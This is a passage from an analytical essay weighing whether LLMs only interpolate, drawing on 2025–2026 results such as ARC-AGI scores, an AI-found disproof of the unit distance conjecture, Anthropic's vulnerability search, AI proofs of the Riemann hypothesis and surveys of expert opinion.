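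In practice, training may not need to avoid local optima. In another LessWrong discussion, *Why does gradient descent always work on neural networks*, a participant quoted Moulton's argument, and the person who asked the question suggested that a good enough answer will usually do. A network playing Go only needs to find a winning move, not the best one.

Moulton writes that people with a statistics background "throw up their hands at deep learning", because by traditional theory "none of it can possibly work", and so they think less of its results than its continued success warrants. In traditional statistics, a model with too many parameters is expected to fit the noise in its data. Part of the disagreement may be about goals. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recalls Leo Breiman's 2001 distinction between a culture that builds simple models to explain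 data and one that seeks accurate predictions from models of any complexity. A black box that uses thousands of genes may be the best way to predict who will get a disease, but it is little use to a biologist who needs a few genes to study in the lab.

Moulton doesn't apply this remark to people who doubt that LLMs understand, though it would be easy to do so. His geometry wouldn't help to refute them either. A network that had memorized every training example would also have a very low penalty, so explaining how training reaches a low penalty doesn't show what the network has learned.

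### Tasks made to be new

Chollet proposed a way to test the sense of interpolation that people intend. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he would change his mind about LLMs after "a critical mass of cases" in which a model met a truly novel task and adapted on the fly. His ARC-AGI tests consist of visual puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. He also qualified his claim in a passage reproduced in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, where he wrote that LLMs can't adapt to novelty, "at least until you start doing active inference". Active inference here roughly means updating the model on the task in front of it, or using the LLM in a search loop.

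Such loops became common. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single puzzle, the defining theme of 2025. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues still thought that leading models reasoned well mainly where they already had the relevant knowledge. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score in the 2026 contest was 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

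In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a harder test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It puts the system in small interactive worlds without instructions, so the system has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it. People can solve all of these worlds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, using a setup that let it carry forward notes it had selected. GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%, though Faisal says this took a special test setup.

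These scores are strong evidence that systems built on LLMs can adapt to new tasks. They are weaker evidence against what Chollet wrote in 2024, because he had made an exception for search loops and the successful systems do a lot of work on each task before they answer. If combining familiar steps in a new order counts as interpolation, then these systems interpolate, but so do people when they solve puzzles that way. And if the term covers working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, we can no longer use it to predict what an LLM will fail to do.

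## How Moulton reads successes, failures and expert opinion

In May 2026, after AI systems had produced a long mathematical proof and found thousands of software vulnerabilities, Moulton asked what would count as intelligent. He said this was intelligence at least within those domains, and didn't make a claim about minds in general.

His post links to Anthropic's report on the vulnerabilities but doesn't name the proof. He most likely meant the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20, two days before Anthropic's report. He said the proof was 250 pages long, which fits the model's working better than the proof itself. The model produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculation, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Mathematicians have since written a complete argument in a few pages.

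### A proof nobody could have copied

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by pairing grid points that aren't neighbors. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the count reaches n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

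OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction generalizes Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Larger number systems, called number fields, have their own whole numbers, which form lattices in many dimensions. Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes, while the model fixed the primes, let the dimension of the number system grow, and projected a piece of each lattice onto the plane.

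The model can't have been reciting a stored disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because nobody had written one and most experts believed the conjecture was true. It may still have recombined stored material. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace the main tools to earlier work in number theory. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, credits current models with original and ingenious ideas.

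These judgments are compatible, because finding the right combination was hard. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and stay in it. Every such choice gives the same bound as Erdős's, so a mathematician who tries this gets no hint that changing the number system helps. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the dimension grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

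Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from what experts already know. If the shortest hints that let an expert reconstruct the proof take k bits, and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. The first term is 2^k because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of them, about a thousand for ten bits and a billion for thirty. For the unit distance proof, his hints include looking for a counterexample and trying number fields of increasing degree. He guesses that the whole list is fairly short, though he says he is speculating wildly. The measure depends on which expert one imagines, but unlike the loose sense of "interpolation", it treats recombination as a matter of degree.

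Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the disproof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one a month earlier. That may be true, but nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also cautions that a published success doesn't show how often models have announced a proof and been wrong. This matters more for Moulton's question, because it means that a success is evidence of what a model can do but poor evidence of how reliably it does it.

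The result also does not settle whether the model understands mathematics as a person does. Thomas Bloom attributes its success to superhuman patience combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. In Moulton's terms, the model has very high coverage and can spend time on unpromising ideas, and few human mathematicians work that way.

### Ten thousand vulnerabilities

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on the first weeks of a project in which the company and about 50 partners used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. The partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned over a thousand open-source projects, where the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202.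 They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The model was therefore better at finding flaws than at judging their severity, so its ability was uneven even within this domain.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that the usual 90-day disclosure period had barely begun and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. The low number of patches is weak evidence about the model's ability. The withheld details are a better objection, since outsiders can't check most of the sample, but some of the evidence comes from the software's owners. Mozilla, for instance, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version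 of Firefox while testing the model.

Moulton's two examples came from different companies' models, so together they don't show that any single system had both abilities.

### The results of October and November

In the autumn Moulton posted or reposted about further mathematical results. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and until then nobody had excluded a strip of any fixed width. On November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the full hypothesis.

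Gowers was relieved in May that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying lots of things and getting lucky. Lucky search is a poor general explanation of the later results, since only 78 of the 372 problems in the October release ended in counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

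The October papers also contain what may be the best mathematical evidence of integration in Moulton's sense. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by Roman Sauer, whose favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The model used the trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Merely storing his papers would have given the model no reason to connect them with either problem. Even if it tried every technique it had learned on every problem, it still had to recognize where this one fit.

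OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made no publishable progress on more than 90% of them. This partly answers Wood's worry about unseen failures. But mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, so the rate doesn't measure how well the model does ordinary mathematics.

The Riemann proof raises a question about human understanding, because mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain to one another why. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a formal proof of about 17 million lines, written for the proof checker Lean. His checks, including one with a separately written checker, found no errors. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's readable guide was still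 unfinished at 265 pages, and its route to the Riemann hypothesis relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, partly because he expects people who grasp the new ideas to do new things with them. One could also test a model's understanding by whether it does new things with an idea. The October release offers a little evidence, since four of its other papers cite the result on the zeta function.

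### Paid work as a measure of breadth

Work in mathematics and software is unusually easy to check, which helps in both training and testing. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers more varied work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was introduced. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

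That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, though the best model still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. The 2.5% did not mark a permanent limit on LLMs, and the Riemann proof did not mean that the same family of models could replace a competent freelancer on most of these projects. Moulton's phrase "within those domains" fits both facts, though the number of domains is growing quickly.

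### Few samples and much computation

In October 2026 Moulton suggested that humans may learn from few samples by using a lot of computation, and that researchers have barely explored this combination. If so, it would help explain how a person gets from the low-coverage end of Moulton's spectrum to the high-integration end.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Alex Warstadt and colleagues, 2023) puts a child's exposure at less than 100 million words by age 13. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a model trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

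But a rough calculation, which isn't Moulton's, suggests that a child uses far more computation per word than a language model does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough. Over 13 years that comes to about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each word a child encounters. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in training, or about 3 × 10¹² a word. On these figures the child uses about a hundredth of the model's total computation but over a thousand times as much per word.

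The calculation makes Moulton's suggestion plausible but doesn't establish it. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and much of what a brain does has nothing to do with words. Children also learn from what they see and touch, so counting only words underestimates how many samples they learn from. Evolution may also have given them a head start.

Researchers neglected this region because text was plentiful and computation was scarce, so it usually made more sense to train on a new page than to use more computation on an old one. Some have since tried the reverse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) reused a small body of text many times, more strongly discouraged the model from fitting the text's quirks, and combined several models. They needed about a fifth as much text for the same result, which is useful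 but tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

Moulton thinks a breakthrough here would matter for LLMs because of reinforcement learning. The arithmetic supports this view. Ordinary training corrects the model at every token, but a pass-or-fail check on a whole attempt yields at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits. An attempt may be a day's worth of programming, so a method that learned more from each one would save a lot of work. It would matter most for tasks that are slow or expensive to check, which include much of what freelancers do.

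### The charge against Bluesky

Around September 2026, Moulton claimed that Bluesky users, like climate deniers, follow a minority of academics who keep making wrong predictions. Surveys of researchers can show whether doubts about LLMs are a minority view, though not whom Bluesky users follow.

Expert opinion depends on the question asked. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2022) asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Fifty-one percent agreed. In a newer survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Both surveys came before the mathematical results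 of 2026, and opinion may have shifted since. Neither shows the level of agreement found in climate science, where John Cook and colleagues (2013) found that 97% of the papers that took a position on human-caused warming endorsed it.

Skeptics weren't the only ones who made bad forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey they had run one year before. Most of the field had been revising its expectations, and the fair complaint is against people who didn't. The comparison with climate denial fits someone who still maintained in late 2026 that LLMs can only repeat their training text, but not a researcher who doubted in 2022 that text alone could produce understanding,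 since about half the field shared that doubt.

Skeptics can reply that their case is more about meaning and social harm than forecasts. This is a good reply on social harm, because the concern raised in the parrot paper about text with no accountable speaker also applies to competent models. Wood has a similar concern about mathematics, where she expects it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. She also points out that OpenAI's paper didn't properly credit closely related earlier ideas.

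The reply only partly succeeds on the question of meaning, because skeptics have often illustrated their claim with failures that newer models have overcome, as with the octopus and the bear. Moulton's criticism is fair against anyone who replaces each failed example with a new one and never counts the failed ones against their claim.

### Retrieval, tradition and an unappealing future

Other writers have looked for a position between seeing language models as parrots and seeing them as minds. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis". He argues that it generates text by formula and that much of human culture is formulaic too, "and that is OK". He also argues that formulas are traditions, and concludes that generative AI is mechanized tradition.

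Retrieval and synthesis are close to coverage and integration, and both writers consider LLMs similar to search engines but not the same. Shalizi's emphasis on formula also suits mathematics better than one might expect. Sauer introduces his own trick with the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse again and again.

The two accounts differ over the word "intelligence". Shalizi's slides quote the historian Jacques Barzun, who distinguished intelligence, which belongs to an individual and dies with its owner, from intellect, a shared store of knowledge and habits that anyone can draw on. An LLM fits Barzun's description of intellect well. Moulton was willing to speak of intelligence, at least within a domain. The unit distance proof supports his usage, because although its tools came from the shared store, somebody or something had to choose them for a problem where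 the traditional advice was against using them.

Shalizi also co-wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans. They compare these models to writing, print and markets, which let people use what others have learned, and they reject the view that LLMs are intelligent agents in the making. A cultural technology can still produce something new, as when a market arrives at a price that none of its participants knew. The comparison fits less well when a model works through a problem alone and returns a finished proof. Moulton's scheme fits this case better because it doesn't require a choice between a tool and an agent.

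Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computational methods, prefers the cultural technology view for another reason. In *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025), he complains that the promised benefit seems to be a superintelligence that takes over human decisions and leaves people with little to do. He cites Moulton on why this future is unappealing. Underwood doubts that it will happen, because people disagree about what they want and need independent critics who can't edit or delete one another. He wants AI to help people map and compare ways of thinking instead. Moulton had found the promised future unappealing almost a year before he asked what would count as intelligent, so his high opinion of LLMs' abilities in mathematics and security doesn't depend on liking the future their makers hope for.
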